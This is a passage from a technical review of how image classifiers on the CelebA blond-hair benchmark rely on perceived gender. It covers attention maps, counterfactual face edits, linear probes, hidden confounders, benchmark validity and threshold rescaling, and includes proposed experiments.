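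A more serious objection is that using only two gender groups can hide the errors that matter most. Annotators had to label everyone male or female, so people whose appearance mixes signs of both genders would fall into both groups, outnumbered in each by conventional-looking people. A classifier could fail on nearly all of them and still have high worst-group accuracy. A third value for unclear cases would expose some of these errors, although looking ambiguous to an annotator is not the same as being non-binary.

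Self-reported labels would answer both objections, but they are difficult to obtain. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that the few face datasets that include non-binary people are not public, because their makers typically took the pictures from social networks without consent. Collecting self-reported labels requires contact with the people pictured, and a dataset of 200,000 pictures from the internet is built without it.

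The reply is therefore a sound defence of measuring errors by perceived gender, but it does not support software designed to identify people's gender. It also leaves open how much, if at all, a gap in error rates between two groups is related to gender.

### What "relies on gender" can mean

Gender in a photograph of a face is made up of many features. Make-up, beards, hair length and face shape each tend to differ between images labelled male and those labelled not male. The literature on spurious correlations nevertheless treats gender as a single feature, like the background in Waterbirds.

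Meister and colleagues tested how far such cues extend in two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and OpenImages. They trained classifiers to distinguish pictures of people labelled female from pictures of people labelled male, while removing more and more of each picture. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, which is 50% for guessing.

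| What the classifier could see (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

Meister and colleagues concluded that the "gender" such a model predicts is close to incoherent. It might amount to the gender of whoever is most likely to hold an umbrella. CelebA's pictures are mostly faces, so scenery should matter less, but the cues within a face also overlap. Serianni and colleagues found that classifiers for Wearing_Lipstick and Male attend to much the same regions of the picture, with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1.

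Two hair-colour networks could have the same accuracy on all four groups but rely on different cues. One might use a beard as evidence against blond hair, and the other might use make-up as evidence for it. Digitally removing a man's beard would then change only the first network's output, and adding lipstick would change only the second's. An experimenter who edited only beards would wrongly conclude that the second network ignores gender. Both networks rely on something that differs between men and women, but an experimenter can test a claim about either one only after specifying the cue.

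The calculation of background rates also becomes more complicated, because it used a single rate of blond hair for each gender. The blond label may be more common among men with long hair than among men with beards, and a network that detects these cues can use a different rate for each group. No single gap in log-odds then separates justified from excessive use of gender.

Removing the statistical link between a network's answers and the Male label does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. In an experiment in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, a training penalty pushed a hair-colour network to give the same answers for men and women with the same true label. The gap between the genders almost disappeared, but worst-group accuracy averaged only 15%, compared with 31% for ordinary training. A network that rarely answers "blond" for anyone would treat men and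 women equally and produce scores like these. According to the paper, the result suggests that another confounder is involved, which could be an unlabelled attribute or the combined effect of several small correlations.

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in four collections of photographs with gender labels other than CelebA. Covering a tenth of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed measured gender bias by up to 175% in models that generate text and up to 43% in versions of CLIP. They advise researchers to report each bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. For CelebA, the equivalent would be to report how a classifier's results vary with hair length, make-up and lighting within each group.

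### How researchers describe and collect the label now

Some recent papers have changed their wording. *Mind the Graph* describes blond hair in CelebA as correlated with "perceived gender", although it also divides people into "males" and "non-males". Meister and colleagues define gender in their datasets as perceived gender expression reduced to two values, then write "male" and "female" to match earlier work. Serianni and colleagues describe blond hair as correlated with a person "being labeled not male", which claims no more than the data show. They kept the label because the research they built on uses it.

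Meister and colleagues call their classifier a "gender artifact model" to make its purpose clear, but concede that the name does not change what it is. The vocabulary has changed more than the groups. The CelebA* training set that Parast and colleagues described in 2026 still consists of blond and non-blond men and women, with no group for people of other genders.

Scheuerman and his co-authors would go further. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), they want companies to replace gender classification with specific labels for what is visible, such as "long hair" or "make-up". This would suit the hair-colour task, where an experimenter needs to know the specific cue. But CelebA is poorly equipped for it, because it has no label for hair length, and Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about heavy make-up in 181 of 1,000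 images and about lipstick in 133, compared with 23 for Male. Specific labels alone also cannot show whether a classifier makes most of its errors on women or on men.

Quaresmini and Zanotti's 2025 proposal gives the person in the picture the final say on their gender label. The software displays a predicted gender and gives the person five seconds to correct it to man, woman or non-binary. It keeps the photograph for further training only if they opt in. The first version was trained on a dataset with two genders, so it mislabels every non-binary person until they correct it.

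Quaresmini and Zanotti raise the objection that the software could ask people their gender instead of predicting it. Another objection is that people might lie to gain an advantage, such as a discounted ticket for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti respond that nobody should use gender recognition to decide who receives a service or benefit, which would remove the reason to lie. The design requires the person to be present when the software assigns the label. CelebA's annotators worked from pictures of people who had no part in the process, so its Male labels cannot be corrected in this way.

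## What trained networks use to recognise blond hair

An ordinary network's low accuracy on blond men could have several causes, including reliance on gender and wrong labels. Researchers cannot distinguish between these using accuracy alone, so they have also mapped which parts of a photograph affect the output, edited faces until the network's answer changed, and tested whether its internal features reveal gender. The results are compatible with some reliance on gender, but each could also be explained in another way.

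### Where the networks look

An attention map is a heatmap of the image regions that most affect a network's output. Serianni and colleagues reasoned that a network which uses gender to recognise blond hair should rely on some of the same regions when it classifies hair colour as when it classifies gender. They made their maps with GradCAM, a standard technique that works on the network's last convolutional layer. For each of many visual patterns, that layer produces a small grid showing how strongly the pattern is present in each part of the photograph. GradCAM calculates how sensitive the output is to each pattern, then adds the grids together, weighted by those sensitivities. The cells with the highest totals contributed most to the output.

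For a network with a single yes-or-no output, standard GradCAM highlights only the evidence for "yes". Serianni and colleagues changed it to highlight the evidence for whichever answer the network gave, so the map for a dark-haired person shows what led to "not blond".

To compare two maps, they scaled each one so that its cells added up to one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of attention that the two maps give to cell $i$, their measure, Attention-IoU, is

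$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i+b_i}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. Scores in between can be higher than the overlap would suggest. For example, if a face had only two regions of equal size, the hair and the eyes, and one map had 80% of its attention on the hair while the other had 80% on the eyes, they would still score 0.64.

Serianni and colleagues first tried the measure on Waterbirds, where they knew what result to expect. They trained networks on datasets that varied in the share of birds shown on their matching background, and compared each map with an outline of the bird. As that share rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap with the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%.

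The CelebA experiment used CelebAMask-HQ, a subset of 30,000 high-resolution images with outlines of the hair, nose and other parts of each face. The results are averages over 20 ResNet-50 networks trained on 70% of the images. Each network apparently predicted all 40 attributes at once. A network trained for the hair-colour benchmark predicts only blond hair, so its training rewards gender features less, and its maps might look different.

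The map for Male was strongest on the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and slightly weaker on the nose and hair. The table shows how closely the maps for five other attributes matched it. The correlation is between the network's predictions for each attribute and its predictions for Male, ignoring the sign.

| Attribute | Correlation with Male | Overlap with the Male map |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing_Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
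| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy_Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond_Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with gender, but the blond-hair map was closer to the Male map than the wavy-hair map was. The difference between the averages of 20 networks was 0.07, with standard deviations across networks of 0.02 and 0.03, so randomness in training is very unlikely to explain it. The difference came mainly from the region around the eyes, where the blond-hair map showed more attention than the wavy-hair map. The blond-hair map also showed more attention on the hair itself.

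Blond hair's score of 0.72 is still fairly low for this measure. Attribute scores ranged from 0.63, for Black_Hair, to 0.94.

The result for glasses shows that a high score does not prove that a network relies on gender. Glasses are only weakly correlated with gender in the networks' predictions, yet the map for glasses matched the Male map better than the blond-hair map did. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the networks were using different features in the same place. To check, they trained separate networks to predict Male on people with glasses and on people without them. The networks trained on people with glasses relied mainly on the mouth instead of the eyes. The researchers concluded that glasses cover features useful for recognising gender, and that the overlap did not come from a bias linking the two attributes.

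### What an unchanged score can show

Serianni and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the gap between blond and wavy hair. The networks predicted wavy hair less accurately, perhaps because its labels are inconsistent, which could have made the wavy-hair maps less informative. Alternatively, the blond-hair overlap might come from a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature linked to both blond hair and gender.

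They tested the second idea by varying how strongly each attribute was correlated with Male in training. They removed images from the four groups in different proportions, keeping the total the same each time, to produce correlations between −0.5 and −0.1. A negative correlation means the attribute is less common among men. They then trained new networks and measured the overlap again.

The wavy-hair score fell as the correlation weakened, but the blond-hair score showed no significant trend. Serianni and colleagues measured these trends with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and near 0 when they have no consistent relation. The paper's text gives a τ of 0.785 for wavy hair and 0.007 for blond hair, while its figure gives 0.778 and 0.073. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion is the same because both blond-hair values are close to zero.

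Weakening the labelled correlation reduced the score for wavy hair but not for blond hair, which suggests that this correlation was not responsible for blond hair's overlap with gender. The researchers inferred that a hidden confounder may connect the two. They repeated the basic comparison, though apparently not this experiment, with a different type of network, and the attributes kept their relative positions.

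The flat score is evidence against the simple explanation that the network uses gender only as a guide to how common blond hair is among men and women. The correlation between the two labels in CelebA's full training set is −0.31. If it were −0.1, with the overall shares of blond people and of men unchanged, 18% of women and 11% of men would be blond. The gap between women's and men's prior log-odds of being blond would fall from 2.73 to 0.60. Gender would then be much less useful to a network that relied on these rates, so its attention should have moved away from the face.

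But the correlation never reached zero, so gender always carried some information about hair colour. Training networks on data with no correlation would be a clearer test, because any remaining overlap could not be due to the labels.

The score would also stay flat if the networks had hardly used gender to begin with. The maps for blond hair and for Male both include the hair, which guarantees some overlap. A ResNet-50 also reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so one cell can contain both an eyebrow and the hair falling over it. Eyebrows may be legitimate evidence of hair colour, since the two often match. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show only location, so features in the same place look alike even if they differ in shape, colour or texture.

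Black hair grows in the same place as blond hair, but its map overlapped less with the Male map, so location alone does not explain the overlap. The networks seem to rely more on regions that matter for gender when recognising blond hair than when recognising black hair. The cause could be a sign of gender, a hidden confounder or the colour of the eyebrows and skin, but the maps cannot show which.

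The scores are also averages over all the test images. At CelebA's usual proportions, only about 40 of the 4,500 test images would show blond men, so these images barely affect the average, although they matter most to the benchmark. For Mustache, Serianni and colleagues calculated separate scores and found an overlap of 0.94 on images labelled not male and 0.84 or less on images labelled male. The same breakdown for blond hair would show whether the networks use the face more when a blond person is a man.

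Serianni and colleagues suggested that methods which rebalance the dataset might struggle with blond hair, because its bias does not come from the labelled correlation. In published results, however, group balancing usually raises worst-group accuracy on this task. It could do this by making a network more likely to predict "blond", without removing the confounder.

### Editing a face until the answer changes

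An experimenter can learn more by changing a photograph and seeing what happens to a network's output than by only observing the network with attention maps. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, did this with counterfactual images, which are edited versions of a photograph that change a classifier's prediction.

Changing the pixels directly does not work well. On a classifier for smiling, it added small swirls to the face and changed the classifier's output without visibly changing the person's expression. The method therefore uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image into a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Because the autoencoder learned from photographs of faces, small changes to the list tend to produce another plausible face.

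To edit a photograph of a blond person, the method first compresses it into a list of numbers $z$. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which changing $z$ would raise the classifier's "blond" output fastest, and moves the opposite way:

$$z_{\text{edited}} = z - \lambda \, \frac{\partial f_{\text{blond}}(D(z))}{\partial z}.$$

Here $D$ is the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds the image, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The method increases $\lambda$ until the "blond" output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. The edit can change anything the classifier responds to, whether hair or face.

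The last step is to run a second classifier, trained to recognise men, on the picture before and after the edit. Cohen and colleagues divide the change in its output by the change in the first classifier's output:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_{\text{male}}(\text{edited}) - f_{\text{male}}(\text{original})}{f_{\text{blond}}(\text{edited}) - f_{\text{blond}}(\text{original})}.$$

A value near 1 means the two outputs rise and fall together, a value near −1 means they move in opposite directions, and zero means the edit did not affect the second classifier.

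The method was tested on a deliberately biased classifier, built by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to that of a smiling classifier. In one example, the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and both the eyebrows and the mouth changed in the edited picture.

They also found that classifiers do not always rely on a correlation in the data. Male and Big_Nose were strongly correlated in CelebA's labels and in the predictions of a set of face classifiers, but the relative change between them was low. A network could likewise ignore gender when it judges hair colour, but the result for noses does not show whether it does.

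For blond hair, the relative change was −0.052 with an ordinary network and 0.025 with a group DRO network. Lowering the "blond" output by 0.6 therefore raised the "male" output by about 0.03 in the ordinary network and lowered it by about 0.015 in the group DRO network. The group DRO network also ranked the test photographs more accurately, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.91. Cohen and colleagues measured AUC only on blond men and non-blond women, so a classifier that confuses hair colour with gender gets a lower score.

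A second comparison, using FLAC, gave a similar result. FLAC trains a network to give similar features to people who share a hair colour but not a gender. It reduced the relative change from −0.081 to −0.039 and raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.93. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the strength of the method, the relative change grew again, to −0.051, and the AUC fell to 0.92.

These links between blond hair and gender are small compared with Waterbirds, where the relative change between an ordinary bird classifier and a classifier for water backgrounds was 0.35. Taken at face value, the CelebA figures suggest that ordinary networks use gender only slightly.

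However, these figures may understate the link because they compare probabilities. Suppose the male classifier gives a blond woman a 0.25% chance of being male. If an edit adds 2.73 to the log-odds, which equals the gap between the background rates, her chance rises to only 3.7%. This large shift in the evidence changes the "male" output by only about 0.03. A confident male classifier would therefore produce small values even if the edits removed strong signs of femininity. In Cohen and colleagues' published matrix of 13 attributes, edits aimed at nine of the other 12 changed the "male" output by a hundredth of the main change or less. Reporting the shift in log-odds would avoid this problem.

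The sign of the −0.052 is ambiguous too. The male classifier presumably also learned from data in which few blond people are men, so blond hair may lower its "male" output. If it does, darkening the hair without changing the face would raise that output. The −0.052 could then come from the male classifier's use of hair colour, even if the blond classifier did not use gender. Cohen and colleagues similarly warn that two classifiers can appear aligned because they share a spurious feature.

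If the same male classifier was used for both networks, this objection affects the comparison between ordinary training and group DRO less than it affects either figure alone. Group DRO changed what the blond classifier responded to, which made the edits slightly less masculine. But the autoencoder can also introduce a bias. It was trained on CelebA and another collection of faces, and it may tend to make a face look more masculine whenever it darkens the hair.

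Cohen and colleagues describe a sample of 1,024 test images with a quarter in each group, which would require 256 blond men. The official test set has only 180, so they must have repeated some images, used another split or used groups of unequal size.

### Encoding gender and using it

Another approach is to test whether a network's features contain information about gender. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* freezes a network trained to recognise blond hair and fits a new linear layer to predict perceived gender from its features. It then scores this layer on data in which hair colour and gender are independent, so that hair colour cannot help predict gender. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

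The networks were trained either on the original data or on 4,096 images balanced so that hair colour and gender were unrelated. The paper reports that half of the non-males and about 7% of the males in CelebA have blond hair, but the figures from the official labels are 24% and 2%, so the original data may have been a different sample.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy in predicting gender from the features |
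|---|---|---|
| Original data | 31% | 87% |
| Balanced data | 67% | 71% |
| Balanced data, network pretrained on other images | 73% | 74% |
| Original data, with a penalty for treating men and women differently | 15% | 63% |

Balancing the training data made gender information harder to recover but did not remove it. Four vision transformers, a newer type of image network, all still encoded gender after training on the balanced data.

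These results do not show that the networks used gender in their answers. Suppose that a network's features consist of two numbers, $h$ for hair colour and $g$ for gender, and that its last layer calculates the score for "blond" as

$$s = w_h h + w_g g.$$

If $w_g$ is zero, gender has no effect on the network's answer, but a new layer trained on the same features could still predict gender perfectly from $g$. That layer's accuracy depends only on the features, while the network's reliance on gender also depends on the weights it gives them.

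In published results, networks that encode gender more strongly do not always have lower worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy nearly doubled while the encoding of gender stayed the same. In the table above, the network with the weakest encoding of gender had the lowest worst-group accuracy. Pretraining increased both the encoding and the accuracy.

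A network that represents hair well may also be unable to avoid encoding some information about gender. Hair length and style differ between men and women, so a network that represented hair in detail but ignored the face could still contain enough information to guess gender better than chance. An accuracy of 71% is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises gender itself.

*Mind the Graph* uses the other results to work out why balancing did not fully succeed. If poor features were the cause, pretraining should have helped, but it raised accuracy without clearly reducing the difference between the network's outputs for men and women. When the researchers then applied the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 15%. This looked similar to their earlier experiment with handwritten digits, in which they had added another confounder, a green cross whose position was correlated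 with the answer. In that experiment the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, apparently because the network relied on the cross instead. They inferred that an unlabelled confounder was probably affecting the CelebA result too.

The analogy is reasonable but not conclusive, because a network that rarely predicted "blond" would score just as badly even with no confounder. The result was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

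### Hair length and waviness

Two studies have inferred a hidden confounder, one because a score did not change and the other because a penalty did not work, but neither identified the feature. Hair length is the obvious candidate, since CelebA does not label it. Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found hair length and the visible area of hair among the dataset's unlabelled biases.

However, some features that differ between men and women stop being useful for predicting hair colour once the data is balanced. Suppose that 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, whatever its colour. In CelebA's training set, 76% of the people labelled blond would then have long hair, compared with 46% of the others, because most blond people in the data are women. If the four groups (blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men) were equal in size, 45% of both blond and non-blond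 people would have long hair, so hair length would no longer help a network predict hair colour.

When each hair-colour group has equal numbers of men and women, hair length helps predict blond hair only if the two are linked among people of the same gender. For example, if 90% of blond women, 75% of other women and 10% of men of any hair colour had long hair, then 50% of blond people and about 43% of the rest would have long hair. A network could learn this link even if researchers balanced the Male label perfectly.

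The same reasoning applies to the flat score for blond hair. Weakening the labelled correlation also weakens any link between a confounder and blond hair that runs through gender, so a confounder could keep the score constant only if it were linked to blond hair within each gender. The maps give no particular support to hair length either, because long hair shows around the neck and shoulders, while the extra overlap between the blond-hair and Male maps was around the eyes. Make-up, eyebrow colour or lighting would fit that location better.

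Waviness is easier to investigate because it has a label. In the networks that Serianni and colleagues trained, wavy hair was about as strongly correlated with gender as blond hair was. An ordinary network might treat waves as a sign of blond hair if blond people in the photographs have wavy hair more often than others of the same gender. Researchers could check this using the existing labels, then compare a network's accuracy on blond men with and without wavy hair. The comparison would be rough because it would split the 180 test photographs of blond men by a label that may be inconsistent.

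Researchers could run the corresponding check for hair length by having annotators record it for the 1,749 images of blond men and for samples of the other groups. This would show whether hair length is linked to blond hair within each gender, and whether ordinary networks misclassify short-haired blond women as they do blond men.

### Whether gender is a hard shortcut

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using five image datasets. Delzer and Bender considered gender in CelebA the most complex of the misleading features, because recognising it means weighing many simpler signs, such as a beard, hairstyle, chin shape and make-up, none of which belongs to only one gender. They therefore expected the shortcut to affect uncorrected networks less on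 this task than on others, where the misleading feature was something like background brightness or watermark opacity.

Their version of the task was much harder than the standard one in other respects. They used only 800 training images and 200 validation images, each 128 pixels square, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. In one variant, 98% of the people in each hair-colour class were of one gender, and the majority gender differed between the classes. This left eight training images in each of the two small groups. In the other variant, which is closer to the original CelebA, 98% of the blond people were women but the non-blond people were evenly split between men and women, so only blond men were scarce.

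The validation set had only two images in each small group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made the choice of settings unreliable across their experiments. They tested on 20,260 other CelebA images, including 165 from the smallest group.

They also tried to find the groups without labels, using SpRAy, a technique that clusters attention maps to identify the different strategies a network uses. It worked less well on the hair-colour task, which they attributed to the complexity of gender. Reliance on gender can appear almost anywhere on a face, whereas reliance on a watermark produces a bright spot in one corner of the map.

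Across the five datasets, the most consistently effective correction was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It edits each training image until the network's prediction changes, much as Cohen and colleagues did. A teacher, either a person or an unbiased network, then judges whether the true class has changed. If the network predicts "not blond" but the teacher still classifies the hair as blond, the method adds the edited image to the training set with the label "blond". Group DRO and a form of last-layer retraining were among the methods that generally did worse, though both normally learn from far more than eight examples of a small group.

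The teacher's judgements would also help show what a network uses. Feedback accuracy, Delzer and Bender's term for the share of edits in which the hair really changed, measures how often the network's answer depends on hair colour. A low share on CelebA would show that the answer often changes while the hair stays blond, and the edited pictures would show what had changed instead.

The argument from complexity is plausible for a network that has only 800 images, but weaker for the standard task. A network can benefit from gender without fully recognising it, since a beard or bright lipstick may be enough. With more data, networks also learn the Male label very well. Serianni and colleagues measured how reliably their networks ranked images with a label above those without it, where 1 is perfect. Male scored 0.994 and Blond_Hair scored 0.96. Gender was therefore no harder to learn than hair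 colour in those networks, although errors in the blond labels probably explain some of the difference. However, a network that learns a feature well when trained to predict it doesn't necessarily use that feature as a shortcut when trained to predict something else.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would change the signs of gender in a photograph, leave the hair unchanged, and measure the change in a network's output. Cohen and colleagues instead edited images until the network's prediction changed, which lets the hair and the face vary together.

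Several annotators would first relabel the photographs using a written definition of blond hair, recording whether each person is blond, how doubtful the colour is and how long the hair is. If an ordinary network's errors on blond men mostly disappeared under the new labels, the experiment could stop there, because wrong labels would be the main cause of those errors.

An editing program would then produce a more masculine and a more feminine version of each face. The experimenter could use the outlines in CelebAMask-HQ to paste the original hair back, in case the program had altered it. Annotators would check that the perceived gender had changed and the hair colour had not. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Balakrishnan and co-authors, that also relies on people to produce synthetic faces differing in a known feature, and note that it takes a lot of manual work. Changing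 the beard, make-up and face shape separately would show which cues matter. Because editing can itself affect a network's output, each photograph would also need a control edit that altered the face by a similar amount without changing its apparent gender.

The main measurement would be the difference in log-odds of "blond" between the masculine and feminine versions. For a network trained on the original data, a difference of about 2.73 would match the background rate under the simple assumptions of the Bayes calculation. The network's answer should then change mainly when the hair colour is doubtful. If the difference were much larger and the answer changed even for plainly blond hair, this would show that the network relies on gender more than the data justify.

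If the difference were close to zero but the network still missed many correctly labelled blond men, facial signs of gender would not be the cause. The experimenter could next lengthen or shorten the hair while keeping the face and the colour fixed. A large effect would suggest that hair length was the cause. If changing the length had no effect either, the cut-off might be too strict, which the experimenter could test by lowering it without retraining.

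Editing the test photographs cannot show what a network would have learned from more examples of blond men, so a different test is needed to tell whether their scarcity matters. One option is to train networks on half of every group, which halves the number of blond men but leaves the correlation unchanged. If accuracy then fell much more on blond men than on blond women, a shortage of examples would be part of the problem.

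The editing experiment would also not be limited to the benchmark's 180 test photographs of blond men, because it compares each photograph with an edited version of itself. It could use the 2,480 test photographs labelled as blond women, editing each face to look male to show how the network treats the same hair on a male-looking face.

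## Whether a good CelebA score shows robustness

Researchers test training methods on CelebA hoping that one that works for blond men will also work on other spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had measured for 22 methods. They calculated how closely the scores on each pair of benchmarks agreed. Scores on CelebA and Waterbirds were only mildly correlated, although researchers use both to test for the same kind of failure. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass and water.

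A high score on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well elsewhere. The disagreement between benchmarks does not show which one is flawed, so Bell and colleagues looked for ways to judge each one.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argued that ordinary training must fail on some group in a benchmark, since otherwise a method has nothing to correct. They measured this by the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained network's accuracy across groups. A benchmark must also give different methods different scores, which they measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Their last requirement, convergent validity, is that benchmarks of similar difficulty rank methods alike. They measured difficulty with a statistic, K, that estimates how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task.

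| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
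| ImageNetBG (objects on varied backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

CelebA has the highest K of the 11 benchmarks in the full comparison, and it passes all three tests. Its spread in accuracy across groups is typical of published results. *Just Train Twice* reports four group accuracies for ordinary training, with a standard deviation of about 24 points.

The size of that failure depends on how researchers tune the network. Puli and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CelebA with many combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and only two combinations gave worst-group accuracy above 60%. They also tested modified losses meant to remove the preference for large margins, and these exceeded 70% with every combination. But the modified losses had extra settings, which Puli and colleagues tuned with group labels for each combination, so part of the advantage may come from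 the additional search.

The spread of 13.90 points across methods corresponds to about 25 of the 180 test photographs of blond men, but the best methods' scores are much closer together. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers can inflate a standard deviation.

The convergent validity figure is a slope that measures how quickly the agreement between two benchmarks falls as their K values move apart. CelebA's 0.34 means that its correlation with another benchmark falls by about 0.34 for each additional unit of difference in K. But the closest benchmark, CheXpert, is already more than one unit away, so the comparison includes no benchmark of similar difficulty to check CelebA's ranking against. The slope shows only that CelebA disagrees more with distant benchmarks than with less distant ones, and it is based on about ten points at most.

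### What K measures

To calculate K, Bell and colleagues train two copies of the same network. One uses ordinary training. The other uses reweighting by group. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

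Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ is the set of photographs in that group and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ is their labels. K is zero if the networks do equally well and positive if reweighting helps. The formula covers the whole group, but the size of the published values suggests that they are averages per photograph. If they are, and the logarithms are natural, a K of 2.39 means that the reweighted network typically gave the correct answer about 11 times the probability that the ordinary network did.

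Earlier studies often measured a spurious correlation with mutual information, which depends only on how often the labels occur together. K also reflects how easily a network can learn each feature. K fell when Bell and colleagues covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise and rose when they covered the birds, although the labels stayed the same. They also removed photographs from CelebA to make subsets of equal size with different correlations between hair colour and gender, and K rose with the correlation.

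Bell and colleagues interpret K as a comparison between a model that can use the spurious correlation and one that is penalized for using it. But reweighting also makes a network more likely to predict "blond", which raises K even if the network detects hair color exactly as before. An ordinary classifier gives the man in the Bayes calculation a 20% chance of being blond and a group-balanced one gives him 92%, which adds $\log(0.92/0.20)$, or about 1.5, to K. The two classifiers differ only in that the second does not account for how rare blond men are in the data.

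The checks on K do not exclude this explanation. Strengthening the correlation in CelebA also widens the gap between the background rates for men and women. Replacing the reweighted network with a group DRO network gave almost the same values across benchmarks (a correlation of 0.97), but group DRO also makes "blond" a more likely answer. K kept roughly the same pattern across benchmarks when Bell and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size, but this stability doesn't show what K measures.

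The background rate probably does not account for all of CelebA's K of 2.39. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for the hair evidence, switching from the true rates to equal ones would give a K of about 0.8. The rest could come from a network that relies on gender more than the rates justify, or from one that is just overconfident. Overconfidence can raise K because K is calculated from the network's probabilities. If the ordinary network gives one blond man a 0.1% chance of being blond and another a 10% chance, it is wrong about both, but the first adds 4.6 more than the second.

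A high K therefore shows that reweighting helps blond men a lot, but it does not establish that the ordinary network uses gender as a shortcut. A stricter test would first adjust the ordinary network's scores for the background rates of men and women, then compare the adjusted network with the reweighted one. Any advantage the reweighted network still had would have to come from something other than the cut-off.

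### Moving the cut-off without retraining

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measured how much changing the cut-off can achieve. They multiplied a trained network's score for each class by a constant for that class, then chose the class with the higher result. With two classes, this moves the cut-off by the same amount for everyone. They chose the constants on the validation set, using its group labels, and left the network unchanged.

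| Training method (ResNet-18, CelebA) | Group labels in training | Worst group before scaling (%) | Worst group after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 34.5 | 82.8 |
| Reweighting by hair colour | No | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.1 | 82.9 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.4 | 89.7 |

Scaling reduced group DRO's lead over ordinary training from 54 points to 7. Just Train Twice and reweighting by hair colour lost all of their advantage, which suggests that on CelebA they mostly have the same effect as a lower cut-off. Seo and Han found that reweighting by hair colour just gives one of the trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy already available from an ordinary network.

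Finding the new cut-off takes few labels. With 1% of the validation set, which would include about two blond men, ordinary training still averaged 79.2% accuracy on the worst group, though with a standard deviation of 10 points.

The improvement lowers average accuracy, which the main results do not show. Seo and Han chose the constants separately for each measure, so the 95.8% average accuracy for the scaled ERM network comes from a different cut-off than the 82.8%. They also summarise the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of the best worst-group accuracy at each level of average accuracy. Ordinary training scored 83.0 on this measure, group subsampling 83.6 and group DRO 87.3. Just Train Twice scored 77.3, so it did worse than ordinary training when average accuracy is also counted.

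On Waterbirds, the same adjustment raised the score of ordinary training only from 76.3% to 81.6%, compared with 88.0% for group DRO. An ordinary bird classifier misclassifies both waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, so a cut-off that helps one group hurts the other. In CelebA, the errors are concentrated on blond men, and lowering the cut-off for "blond" corrects many of them.

This difference may help explain why the same methods can have such different results on CelebA and Waterbirds. Reweighting by class raised worst-group accuracy by 36 points on CelebA and lowered it by 0.2 points on Waterbirds. A researcher who saw only the CelebA result could conclude that class reweighting is a strong remedy for spurious correlations.

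The seven-point gap that remains after scaling is compatible with a network that uses gender only to estimate how common blond hair is, because no single cut-off would then be right for both men and women. The bell-curve model predicts worst-group accuracy of about 88% with the best single cut-off and 94% with a separate cut-off for each gender. Both predictions are about five points too high, but the difference between them is close to the measured gap. The match could be a coincidence, since the model is crude and the scores have standard deviations of one to three points over three runs.

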